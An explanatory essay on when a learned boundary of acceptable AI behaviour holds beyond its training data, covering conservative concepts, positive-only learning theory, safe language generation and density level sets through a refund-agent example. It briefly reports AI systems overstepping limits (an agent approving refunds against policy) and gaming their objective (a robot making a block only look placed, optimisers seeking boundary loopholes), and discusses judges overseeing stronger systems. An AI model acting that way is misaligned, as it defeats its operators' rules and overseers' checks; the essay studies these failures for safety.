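# When a learned boundary of acceptable behaviour can be trusted outside its training data

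## What a learned boundary is and what lies outside its data

A learned boundary is an estimate, made from data, of the line between permitted and forbidden behaviour for an AI system. Engineers use one when they cannot write down the rule but can record examples of conduct that people accept. A driving system may get its limits from recordings of careful drivers, and a customer-service agent from the past decisions of human staff. Such a system eventually meets a case that its data did not cover, and somebody has to decide whether to trust the boundary there.

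The rule is often hard to write down. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) review methods that infer limits from expert behaviour. They point out that in many real tasks the limits change with time and context and depend partly on the expert's own experience. Their example is merging onto a highway, where the distance between cars can shrink when traffic is dense and slow and the weather is good, but must grow when cars move fast in bad weather. Drivers manage this every day, though few could state the safe distance as a formula.

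Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. They still prefer clear rules where errors are so severe that predictability matters most, which is a fair caution against learning a limit that could be written down.

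Examples of forbidden conduct would help a great deal, but collecting them can mean letting that conduct happen. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, note that even methods that learn from stored data rather than live trial and error have relied on records from controllers that may break the rules. Such records can be difficult or unsafe to gather, so many projects have examples only of permitted conduct.

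### The acceptable set and the two errors

The acceptable set is the true set of permitted behaviours or states. The learner is the algorithm that estimates this set using only demonstrations, which are recorded examples of behaviour that people take to be acceptable. People can be wrong about what is acceptable. For example, *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) notes that many human drivers roll slowly through a stop sign where the law requires a full stop.

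Let *A* be the acceptable set and *Â* the region that the estimate marks as permitted. A false acceptance is a case in *Â* but outside *A*, which means the system marks a forbidden case as permitted. A false refusal is a case in *A* but outside *Â*, which means the system refuses an acceptable case.

In an invented example, an online shop wants an AI agent to approve refunds. (Amazon Web Services announced real agents of this kind on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).) The shop's agent learns from refunds that staff approved in the past, each described by two numbers, the amount (0 to 200 dollars) and the days since purchase (0 to 30). Staff follow an unwritten rule that allows refunds of up to 100 dollars at any time in the 30 days, but larger refunds only in the first 7 days.

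On a chart of amount against days, the acceptable set is L-shaped. It is the 200-by-30 rectangle minus the expensive, late corner, which takes up about 38% of the area. Every demonstration lies in the L, but together they include amounts up to 200 dollars and days up to 30. A learner that records only the range of each number will therefore approve 180 dollars on day 25, which is a false acceptance. An overcautious learner that stops at 100 dollars will refuse 150 dollars on day 3, which is a false refusal.

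False acceptance is usually the worse error, because a refusal tends to leave the situation as it was. A customer who is wrongly refused can complain and a manager can correct the mistake, but money the shop has paid out may never be recovered. False acceptances may also go unnoticed, because a customer who gets too much has no reason to complain. The news outlet Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan of IBM described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the same report, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale.

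A little arithmetic shows how unequal costs move the boundary. Let *p* be the probability that a request is forbidden, *c*ₐ the cost of a false acceptance and *c*ᵣ the cost of a false refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *p* × *c*ₐ, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*ᵣ. The shop should approve only when

*p* < *c*ᵣ / (*c*ₐ + *c*ᵣ).

If a wrong payment costs 150 dollars and a wrong refusal costs 10 dollars of staff time, the agent should refuse any payment whose probability *p* of being wrong is above 10/160, or about 6%. But *p* is hardest to estimate for payments unlike those in the training data.

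Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. A medical assistant that withholds an urgent warning, for example, does harm by refusing. But where refusing does little harm and acceptance is irreversible, a designer may decide to tolerate no false acceptances. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) describes an estimate that suits this decision, the smallest concept consistent with the examples. This concept is closely related to the closure, which is the set of points that every hypothesis consistent with the examples marks as permitted.

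### Four senses of "outside the data"

People use "outside the data" to describe at least four different situations, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

The mildest case is a gap between examples. The shop's records might hold approved refunds of 40 dollars on day 10 and 44 dollars on day 12, with nothing at 42 dollars on day 11. Customers do make such requests, but the sample happened to miss this one. More records would fill the gap, and it is reasonable to assume that the rule does not change over so short a distance. The assumption can fail over longer distances. Refunds of 90 dollars on day 19 and 150 dollars on day 5 are both permitted, but the case halfway between them, 120 dollars on day 12, is forbidden.

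That halfway case lies in a region with no examples, and more data of the same kind will not help. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all its probability. Expensive, late refunds lie outside the support of the approved refunds, so a million more approvals would add no examples of them. Having no examples of a case does not prove that it is forbidden. Few customers bother to reclaim 2 dollars on day 29, so the records may contain no such refunds even though the rule allows them.

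Such regions are easy to overlook when each feature looks familiar. The agent has seen 180-dollar refunds and it has seen day 25, but never the two together. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, gives a well-known example in which a classifier is trained on pictures of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forests, all taken on cloudy days. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "brighter pixels" all fit the pictures perfectly, and they give different answers only for a new combination, such as a tank on a cloudy day.

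A change in the system or its environment can put a case outside the data even when its numbers fall in the middle of the chart. Suppose the shop shortens the period for expensive refunds from 7 days to 3. A refund of 150 dollars on day 5 was a demonstration last month and is now forbidden. Or a software update might make the "days" field count from delivery instead of purchase, so that the same number describes an older purchase. Checking only the amount and days would not reveal either change. Digital Today reports a real case in which a beverage maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Researchers call cases out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data, often from regions where the training data has little or no probability. The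 new holiday labels fit that description. The shortened refund period is harder to detect, because the requests can look exactly as before even though the set of acceptable refunds has changed.

An optimiser can also seek out the cases that the boundary gets wrong. For example, a learned boundary might be almost right but accept refunds of up to 110 dollars after day 7, when the true limit is 100. If ordinary customers rarely ask for between 100 and 110 dollars that late, the mistake might affect one request in a thousand. But a fraudster can probe the agent for the largest late refund it will approve, find that it is 110 dollars, and ask for that every time. The same happens without fraud if the agent chooses the amount and its training rewards pleasing customers.

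*Edge instantiation*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the general pattern, in which the highest-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme edge of the possible solutions, where it may look bizarre to the people who set the goal. An error rate measured on ordinary requests bounds an optimiser's errors only to the extent that something limits how unnatural its choices can be.

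### Drawing the boundary narrowly on purpose

One response is to prefer a narrow boundary from the start. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* defines the goal as a simple boundary that classifies as few instances as possible as positive. In its example, somebody says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which resemble the examples only in being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and more conservative, with nine members. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated but narrower, with seven members, since it drops 9 and 15. The bare list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is as narrow as possible, but it isn't simple and could never approve a new case.

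So the two demands conflict, and the page gives no rule for weighing one against the other. One reader objected that four numbers are too few to make "prime" count as a simple idea. The objection matters in practice because what counts as simple depends on the concepts the learner already has. A learner that has the concepts "expensive" and "late" might find the shop's L-shaped rule quickly, while one that can only set upper and lower limits on each number cannot express it.

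The burrito problem applies the idea to action. The task is to have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers show it five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule won't exclude poison, because none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin or, if they ruled that out too, a radioactive isotope of iodine. Conservatism is meant to spare them having to think of every poison. A conservative system should make a sixth burrito much like the first five, none of which was poisonous.

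Arbital adds that the narrow concept has to cover the things in the world that cause the sensor readings, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images. A comment on Arbital's list of open subproblems recounts a robotics experiment, described by the researcher Chelsea Finn, in which this went wrong. The team trained a robot to recognise a block in a slot and then to put the block there, but the robot put it where it only looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot. Adding information about the robot's joint positions fixed the problem. For the refund agent, the equivalent is to go by the actual date of purchase rather than the number a customer typed into the form.

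Readers of the page suggested that a designer could get the same result from an ordinary classifier by making the penalty for a false acceptance 100 times that for a false refusal and adding a term that favours simplicity. This is sensible, but a training penalty applies only to mistakes that the labelled examples expose. If the training set contains no poisoned burrito, a rule that accepts poisoned burritos incurs no penalty for doing so. The problem is worse for the refund agent, which has no forbidden examples and therefore no false acceptances to penalise.

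Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, questioned whether conservatism needs separate work. He felt "hopeless" about getting a system to extend "burrito" to new cases in the way its designer intended. But the designer could instead define a burrito as whatever some judging process would identify as one, given enough time, and hope only that the system avoids mistakes. If people can run that process, he argued, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will use it because doing so earns high reward, so ordinary training will produce caution.

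Yudkowsky replied that generalising narrowly from sample burritos looked much easier than building an ideal judge. He also asked whether the judge was supposed to be immune to tampering and to poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system it checks. If it examines 1% of cases, it can use 50 times the system's resources on each and still use half as much overall. He thought this was probably enough but was not certain, and he called the contest between the judge and the system it checks the biggest open problem for his approach.

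For the refund agent, the judge is a manager who can investigate any request properly, so the shop can measure false acceptances instead of guessing at them. But if she checks one refund in a hundred, the other ninety-nine go out unexamined, which is tolerable for refunds but much less so for an act that nobody can reverse. Many projects have only old demonstrations and no such judge, a situation Christiano considered hopeless.

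Even when it works, a narrow boundary rejects good novelties along with bad ones. Some researchers instead want systems to extend their concepts sensibly when the world turns out to be different, as physicists did with "mass" after special relativity. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, discusses how a system might do this. A shop that starts selling concert tickets would want something like this. Until the shop has it, refusing and asking a person is safer.

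Arbital acknowledges the weak point of its proposal. If a designer relies on conservatism to restrain a powerful optimiser, conservatism becomes a critical component, and the optimiser may search for loopholes in what counts as conservative. Even a simple, narrow concept might include a few dangerous members, and strong optimisation is good at finding them. The page suggests sending unusual steps in a plan to the user for checking, which brings back the familiar weaknesses of human checkers. It also suggests a definition under which a case is exceptional if it is the only "conservative" one with the special property the optimiser is looking for, but notes that every planned event is special in at least one way, because the AI planned it.

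### What to ask of a guarantee

The meaning of a guarantee about a learned boundary depends on which error it bounds, and as a share of what. Suppose 10,000 refund requests arrive and 100 of them are forbidden. An agent that approves everything is wrong in 1% of its approvals, but it accepts 100% of the forbidden requests. "At most 1% false acceptance" is therefore true as a share of approvals and false as a share of forbidden requests. A bound on false refusals would give no protection here, since this agent never refuses.

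Next, we need to establish which distribution the bound covers. Much of learning theory offers "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which, with high probability over the sample, the average loss on new cases is close to the best achievable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that such a guarantee covers one measure of loss and one distribution, and does not by itself show that the system achieves what people wanted. They compare two driving models trained to imitate humans. One predicts routine driving on wide roads slightly better but handles rare hazards much worse. It can still have the lower average loss because hazards are rare. In the shop, if late and expensive requests make up 1% of the total, an agent can get every one of them wrong and still be 99% accurate.

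Finally, a guarantee needs an assumption that extends it from the examples to the new case. The assumption may be that future requests resemble past ones, that every demonstration was permitted, or that the learner can represent the true rule. Each of these can be false without the training data showing it. For example, if the refund agent can represent only rectangular boundaries, no number of approved refunds will teach it to exclude refunds that are both expensive and late while still allowing those that are only one or the other.

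## Working out what permitted examples alone can prove

Approved refunds prove something about a new request only when combined with an assumption about what the rule could be. Learning theorists state this assumption as a hypothesis class, a set *H* of candidate rules that each permit some cases and forbid the rest. For the refund agent, *H* might contain every rule that sets lower and upper limits on both the amount and the days. On the chart of amount against days, each rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

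### The cases that every remaining rule permits

Demonstrations eliminate candidates. If staff approved 90 dollars on day 19, and they were right to, then any rule that forbids that refund is wrong. The version space is the set of rules in *H* that permit every demonstration. The closure consists of the cases that they all permit, so for a set of demonstrations *S*,

closure(*S*) = the intersection of all *h* in *H* with *S* ⊆ *h*.

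Suppose that the acceptable set *A* belongs to *H* and that every demonstration lies in *A*. Then *A* is in the version space, so any case that every rule in the version space permits also lies in *A*. The closure therefore never accepts an unacceptable case.

This proof doesn't rely on probability, so it holds with as few as one demonstration, for requests unlike any in the records, and against a fraudster who repeatedly probes the agent. But it assumes both that the true rule is in the class and that every demonstration really was permitted.

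We need probability to work out how many permitted cases the closure excludes. For rectangles, the closure is the bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains all the demonstrations. In a simpler shop whose true rule is a rectangle, the box lies inside that rectangle, so the agent's only errors are refusals of permitted requests that fall between the two.

Let *ε* be the share of permitted requests that the shop is willing to refuse wrongly, and *δ* the chance it will take of getting a worse box than that. Along each side of the true rectangle, mark off a strip just wide enough to hold *ε*/4 of the permitted requests. If at least one demonstration lands in each of the four strips, the margin outside the box holds at most *ε* of the permitted requests. A random demonstration misses a given strip with probability 1 − *ε*/4, so *n* independent demonstrations all miss it with probability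 (1 − *ε*/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*εn*/4). With four strips, the chance that any of them stays empty is at most 4e^(−*εn*/4). This is no more than *δ* when

*n* ≥ (4/*ε*) ln(4/*δ*).

For *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80, or about 350.6, so 351 approvals are enough. The shop can then be 95% confident that the agent refuses at most 5% of permitted requests. This figure assumes that the approved requests are drawn independently from the same distribution as future permitted requests. The guarantee that the agent accepts no forbidden requests does not need this assumption.

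### When the true rule is outside the class

The original shop's rule is L-shaped rather than rectangular, so the proof does not apply to it. The bounding box wrongly accepts a request for 180 dollars on day 25, and further approvals cannot correct this because they can only enlarge the box. Eventually the box fills the whole chart, and the agent approves every forbidden request on it.

The shop could easily miss the problem. If it tests the agent on approved refunds held back from training, the agent will do very well, because such a test measures only false refusals. Approvals also can't disprove the assumption that the rule is a rectangle, since any finite set of points fits inside some rectangle.

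The shop could instead assume only that if a refund is permitted, any refund that is no larger and no later is permitted too. The L-shaped rule satisfies this assumption. The closure now has a staircase edge, and the agent approves a request only if staff once approved a refund at least as large and at least as late. It will never approve 180 dollars on day 25, because staff who follow the rule never approve anything that large that late. It will approve 2 dollars on day 29 once the records contain, say, 40 dollars on day 30, even if no customer has ever made such a small late request. If permitted requests were spread evenly over the L, then after 1,000 recorded approvals the agent would refuse only about 1.3% of permitted requests.

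The staircase is also sensitive to single errors. If an employee mistakenly approves 195 dollars on day 29 just once, the agent will accept about 91% of the forbidden corner from then on. A designer who relies on a closure should therefore check the most extreme demonstrations by hand, since they determine the boundary.

### Which classes can be learned from permitted examples

The 1.3% figure depends on the distribution of requests. The usual theory is stricter and requires enough examples for any distribution. In positive-only PAC learning, the learner receives independent examples of permitted cases only, but its error includes mistakes on both permitted and forbidden cases.

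The answer depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for each subset of them, some rule in the class permits exactly that subset. For rectangles the VC dimension is 4. Four points in a diamond meet this condition, but no five points do, because any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points must also contain the rest.

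When a learner has both permitted and forbidden examples, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With permitted examples alone, the class of all finite intersections of those rules must have finite VC dimension. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus. Intersections matter because the closure is an intersection of rules. Rectangles meet the condition easily, since the intersection of two overlapping rectangles is another rectangle.

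A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, such as all refunds for which the amount plus 5 dollars per day is at most 150 dollars. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but their intersections have an infinite VC dimension because they include every convex polygon. If any number of points lie on a circle, a polygon with some of them as its corners contains those points and none of the others (for one or two points, a very thin polygon works). Polygons can therefore separate any selection of the points from the rest, however many points there are.

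In practice, the learner refuses nearly everything. Under the half-plane assumption, the closure is the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape a rubber band would make around them. If all the permitted cases lie on a circle, the hull meets the circle only at the demonstrations, so the learner refuses every new permitted case, however many demonstrations it has collected. A learner that accepted any point outside the hull would be accepting a point that some half-plane consistent with the demonstrations forbids.

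L-shaped rules fail for the same reason. Their intersections are staircases with any number of steps, and a staircase can pick out any subset of points along a falling diagonal. If every permitted request lay on such a diagonal, so that later requests were always smaller, no request would be both as large and as late as another, and the agent would refuse every new one. So the class that contains the shop's true rule is not learnable from approvals alone, although it is learnable from approvals and refusals together. (An agent that could ask staff about cases of its own choosing could find the corner of the L with a few questions.)

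This is a worst case, and real customers may be much more helpful. The shop can either justify an assumption about where requests fall or accept that it has no limit on false refusals. Either way, there are no false acceptances if the two premises hold. Theorists of out-of-distribution detection face a closely related problem, because they too have examples from only one side of the boundary.

### When the learner must choose a rule from the class

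So far the learner could mark out any region, but a proper learner must output a rule that belongs to *H*. The shop might need a proper learner if its payment software accepted only certain kinds of rule. This restriction makes no difference to which classes are learnable from both kinds of example, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that it does when the learner has only permitted examples.

The simplest example has two possible rules, one permitting cases 0 and 1 and the other permitting 0 and 2. If every demonstration is a 0, the closure contains only 0, but neither rule permits 0 alone. The learner has to pick one of the two rules, and more 0s do not help it choose. If it picks the wrong one, it may accept a forbidden case that makes up half of all requests.

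With more rules to choose from, a learner can choose at random to reduce the chance of permitting any particular forbidden case. Suppose that each rule permits case 1 and exactly one other case, and that every demonstration shows case 1. A learner that picks the other case at random from 1,000 possibilities has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting any particular forbidden case. A deterministic learner always picks the same case from the same sample, and if that case is forbidden and makes up half of all requests, the learner is wrong half the time. Some classes of rules are therefore learnable only with randomness, though Ben-David and colleagues show that very few random bits are enough.

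The general condition is called uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance *η*, there must be a number *M* such that, for any set of demonstrations, some list of *M* rules fits them all and at most a share *η* of those rules permit any given case outside the closure. *M* may depend on *η* but not on the demonstrations. A class is properly learnable from permitted examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

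This refutes a 1987 conjecture by Balas Natarajan. He had shown that a proper learner that must never make a false acceptance needs a class that contains all its own closures, and he conjectured that the same was true if false acceptances only had to be rare. The counterexample is a class with the rules {1}, {2} and {1, 2, *i*} for every *i* ≥ 3. The closure of a sample of 1s and 2s is {1, 2}, which is not in the class, but a learner can keep the expected error small by outputting {1, 2, *i*} with a random *i*.

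Empirical risk minimisation, a standard method in machine learning, outputs a rule that makes as few errors as possible on the training examples, which here means a rule that permits all of them. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner using this method can learn the same class. A sample with one 1 and otherwise only 2s can turn up with a probability of at least a quarter. The learner then has to include both numbers, so it outputs {1, 2, *a*} with some fixed *a*, and it fails on a distribution that puts half its weight on *a* when *a* is forbidden. A different deterministic learner succeeds by ignoring whichever of 1 and 2 is very rare and otherwise using the number of 1s in the sample in place of a random choice.

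However, a random choice gives poor protection against an optimiser, because the guarantee is an average over a distribution fixed before the learner made its choice. Once the rule is in use, it accepts particular forbidden cases, and a fraudster who can probe the agent will look for them. If a false acceptance would be irreversible, it is better to use the closure, even though its boundary may not belong to the class.

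### Producing permitted actions without knowing the whole rule

An agent often only needs to find something permitted to do, rather than judge every case put to it. Theorists have studied this difference using languages, where a language is a set of strings and can represent the acceptable outputs.

E. Mark Gold posed the original problem in 1967. An adversary picks a language from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold showed that this is possible for every finite list but impossible for some infinite ones (recounted in Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026, *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*). Dana Angluin found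 the exact condition in 1980. Each language must have a finite "telltale" set of strings such that no other language on the list contains the telltale and is a proper subset of that language. Even the list of all regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise, fails this condition.

*No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) gives a list of rules, each permitting all strings but a finite, possibly empty, set of exceptions. After any number of permitted examples, there may be no exceptions, or a string that has not yet appeared may be forbidden. The rule with no exceptions therefore has no telltale, and identification fails.

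In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set a weaker requirement. Their generator only has to output new strings, all of which must belong to the target language after some finite time. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. If only finitely many strings are excluded, a generator can work through all the strings in a fixed order and will eventually pass the last exception without identifying the exceptions.

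Their general algorithm tracks "critical" languages, meaning those that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits them. The generator outputs a new string from the last critical language it has found. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this works because the true language becomes critical after enough examples. Any critical language later on the list must then lie inside the true one, so its strings are safe to use. However, the outputs may become less varied, because they may come from an ever smaller part of what is permitted.

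A closure would be useless here because it would contain only the examples. For any string that has not yet appeared, some rule on the list makes that string an exception. An agent that insisted on proof could therefore only repeat what it had been shown. The generator does new things, but it falsely accepts some along the way.

### Why "in the limit" gives no date

A guarantee that errors stop after some finite time does not specify that time. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of computer-checked definitions and proofs, sets out three versions of the guarantee. In generation in the limit, the time of the last error may depend on both the target language and the order of the examples. In non-uniform generation, errors stop after a number of distinct examples that may depend on the target but not on their order. In uniform generation, the same number works for every target. Because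 the shop does not know the target, only the uniform version could give it a number of examples after which errors stop.

The rules with finite exceptions show that the weakest version guarantees little. Li and colleagues point out that, for any number of rounds *T*, there is a rule compatible with the examples under which all *T* of the generator's outputs were wrong. The generator also gets no feedback on its outputs, so nobody could tell when it had made its last error. The number of examples needed can exceed any computable bound even for simple formal languages, according to a summary in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) of work by Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) in *Language Generation*.

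The problem is easier when the true language is on a finite list. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) counts mistakes rather than the time until the last one. Its algorithm gives each of the *N* languages on the list a weight of 1, then outputs the new string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the algorithm drops every language that does not contain the example and doubles the weight of each remaining language that does not contain the string it just output. The total weight never rises above *N*, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true language, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or 9 for a list of 1,000 languages.

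But the few mistakes may come very late. Suppose that two languages have a million strings in common and the adversary reveals those first. A generator can be right a million times by using only those strings, but it then has to choose between the two languages, and the adversary can make its choice wrong. A long record without errors is therefore weak evidence that the generator will make no more. If the forbidden act is irreversible, even one mistake may be unacceptable, so a limit of nine may not be enough protection.

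### When there are harmful examples too

Showing the learner some forbidden strings may not solve the problem. Anastasopoulos and colleagues study a learner that receives labelled examples from a target language *K* and a harmful language *H*. The languages can overlap, so a string may first appear as a member of *K* and only later as harmful. The learner must output new strings that are in *K* but not in *H*. If there are only finitely many of these, or none, it must eventually refuse to output anything.

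They prove that no algorithm can do this for every pair of lists. In one construction, the adversary reveals strings as though *K* and *H* were a pair that leaves plenty of safe outputs. If the algorithm never produces a safe output, the adversary keeps to that pair and the algorithm fails. If it does produce one, the adversary moves on to a larger pair that fits everything shown so far and also seems to leave plenty of safe outputs. If this goes on forever, the revealed strings belong to a pair with no safe outputs, so the algorithm fails because it should have settled on stopping and never did.

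The construction works even if the algorithm can check whether one language lies entirely inside another. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. A learner could use a safe generator to test which candidate languages lie inside others, and so find the smallest one that fits the examples. This argument assumes that after some finite time the generator is right about every pair of candidates, which is a strong assumption when there are infinitely many.

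The harmful examples are of limited help because the learner never has all of them at any finite time, and some forbidden strings may be in neither language. Safe generation becomes possible if both languages are identifiable and the learner can ask whether one lies inside the other. It is also possible if every pairing of a target with a harmful language leaves infinitely many safe strings. To rely on this second condition, a designer would need to know in advance that the agent will never run out of harmless things to do, whatever turns out to be harmful. Even then, the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how many harmful outputs come first.

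## Estimating the region where demonstrations are dense

A closure depends on a hypothesis class, and a shop that cannot say what form its refund rule takes does not have one. It can instead make an assumption about where the demonstrations fall. The agent then approves a request if staff have often approved similar requests, and refuses all others.

Statisticians make "often" exact with the density *p*(*x*), the probability per unit of volume around a point *x*. On the refund chart, volume means area, measured in dollar-days. The L-shaped permitted region covers 3,700 of the chart's 6,000 dollar-days. If approved refunds are spread evenly over the L, the density is 1/3,700, or about 0.00027, everywhere in the L and zero in the forbidden corner.

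### Level sets, minimum-volume sets and the support

The level set at level *λ* contains the points where the density is at least *λ*:

Γ(*λ*) = {*x* : *p*(*x*) ≥ *λ*}.

The minimum-volume set of mass *m* is the smallest region that contains a probability of at least *m*. A designer who wants the agent to cover 95% of ordinary permitted requests with as little of the chart as possible would use the minimum-volume set of mass 0.95. The support is the limiting case, in which the mass reaches 1 and the level falls to zero.

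Level sets and minimum-volume sets are nearly the same. If a region leaves out some dense points and includes some sparse ones, swapping the sparse points for a smaller patch of dense ones reduces the volume and keeps the probability the same. A minimum-volume set must therefore take the densest points first, as a level set does. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, note that every level set is a minimum-volume set but that the converse can fail. For example, the level set of the evenly filled L at any positive level is either the whole L or nothing, while any half of the L is a minimum-volume set of mass 0.5. According to *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017), if the density is bounded and has no flat parts, each mass has exactly one minimum-volume set, which is a level set.

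Scott and Nowak prefer to fix the set's probability mass rather than a density level. If the shop starts to record amounts in cents, every density falls by a factor of 100, and a level chosen for dollars would exclude everything. The minimum-volume set of mass 0.95 would still contain the same requests. The mass is also easy to interpret, because 0.95 means the agent will refuse up to 5% of permitted requests by design, even with unlimited data.

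### The plug-in estimator

The most direct way to find the region is a plug-in estimator, which uses an estimated density in place of the true one. It begins with a density estimate, often of the form

*p̂*(*x*) = (1 / *nh*ᵈ) × the sum over all demonstrations *X*ᵢ of *K*((*x* − *X*ᵢ)/*h*).

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *d* the number of features. The method places a bump, the kernel *K*, on every demonstration, and the bandwidth *h* sets its width. With a box-shaped kernel, this amounts to counting neighbours. Suppose the shop has 1,000 approvals and counts those within 10 dollars and 1 day of a new request, a box of 40 dollar-days. If it finds 11, the estimated density is 11/(1,000 × 40), or about 0.00028.

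The shop can set the density level *λ* directly or choose it so that 95% of demonstrations have an estimated density above it. To find the 95% level, the shop should use demonstrations held back from the density estimate, because each demonstration raises the estimate at its own position. The agent then approves any request whose estimated density is above *λ*.

With *λ* at 0.00005, the agent approves a request only if it has at least three neighbours. A request for 180 dollars on day 25 has none, so the agent refuses it. The box around a forbidden request for 105 dollars on day 15 runs from 95 to 115 dollars, so a quarter of it lies in the L and holds 2.7 approvals on average. There is about an even chance that the records contain at least three, in which case the agent approves the request. With a box a tenth of the size, the agent would approve fewer forbidden requests, but the box would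 hold only about one approval on average even deep inside the L, and the agent would find no neighbours for about a third of ordinary permitted requests.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, describe a different failure. Suppose the density is exactly 1/2 between 0 and 1 and lower everywhere else, and the designer wants only points with a density strictly above 1/2. No such points exist, but an estimate that is too high by any amount can include the whole interval. To prevent this, they keep only points whose estimated density is at least the threshold *λ* plus a small offset, which shrinks as data accumulate. A cautious designer would want such an offset anyway, since it narrows the region.

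### How fast the error falls

Rigollet and Vert measure error by the volume of the region where the estimated and true level sets disagree. They consider the least favourable density in a broad class and ask how small an estimator can make the expected error. The answer, which statisticians call the minimax rate, is

(*n* / log *n*)^(−*γβ*/(2*β* + *d*)),

up to a constant factor. The smoothness *β* describes how well a polynomial approximates the density near the level. With *β* = 1, the density changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and a larger *β* means a smoother density. The margin exponent *γ* describes how much of the space has a density close to *λ*. The volume of points whose density differs from *λ* by less than a small amount *ε*, but not by zero, must be at most a constant times *ε*^*γ*. The standard case is *γ* = 1, in which the density crosses the level at a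 definite slope. A density that lingers near *λ* has a smaller *γ* and makes the boundary harder to find.

Rigollet and Vert prove that the plug-in estimator with an offset achieves this rate when *γ* times the smaller of *β* and 1 is at most 1. They also prove that no estimator can improve on the rate when *γβ* is at most 1.

With *β* = *γ* = 1, the error falls as *n*^(−1/(2+*d*)), ignoring the logarithm. Halving the error takes 2^(2+*d*) times as much data, which is 16 times with 2 features and about 4.2 million times with 20. If the shop had 1,000 approvals and described each by 20 features, it would need over 4 billion approvals to halve its error.

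Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed. If the density has smoothness *β* = 2, halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about 4,100 times the data. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) shows that if the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, such as the set of sparse vectors, the error of a density estimate falls at a rate set by the surface's dimension. *Breaking the Curse with BAND* (2026) replaces the number of features in the exponent with a smaller number when the dependence between features is sparse. Such structure is common in recorded behaviour, but an agent that chooses its own actions may not preserve it. Active level-set estimation needs less data because it asks for labels near the boundary, but someone must provide them.

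Estimating the support is somewhat easier. *Adaptation to lowest density regions with application to support recovery* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) gives a rate of *n* to the power −*γβ*/(*β* + *d*), up to logarithms. With *β* = *γ* = 1, halving the error takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions and about 2.1 million times as much in 20. The estimate varies less where the density is low, so a narrower bandwidth can locate the edge there. An ordinary plug-in estimator lacks this advantage because it uses one bandwidth for the whole space.

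An estimate of the support can also be much too small. Baldin (2017), in *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation*, studies this problem for closures. In one simulation with a ring and a small disc inside it, the closure had an area of 0.307 when the true area was 0.620. Multiplying the closure's area by a factor based on how many points lay in the interior gave 0.578. This correction works well for estimating volume, but a designer who stretches the region itself by that factor loses the closure's protection against false acceptance.

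### A small average error can hide a large local one

Suppose the agent's boundary is perfect except that it also accepts every late refund between 198 and 200 dollars. This strip covers less than 1% of the chart, so the error in volume is tiny. But its far end is about 100 dollars or 23 days from any permitted refund, and a fraudster needs to find only one point in the strip to get a refund that should be refused.

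The Hausdorff distance between the estimated region and the true level set measures this kind of error. It is the largest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point of the other. If it is small, every wrongly accepted case lies close to a case that is in the level set, which limits how much a fraudster can gain by probing.

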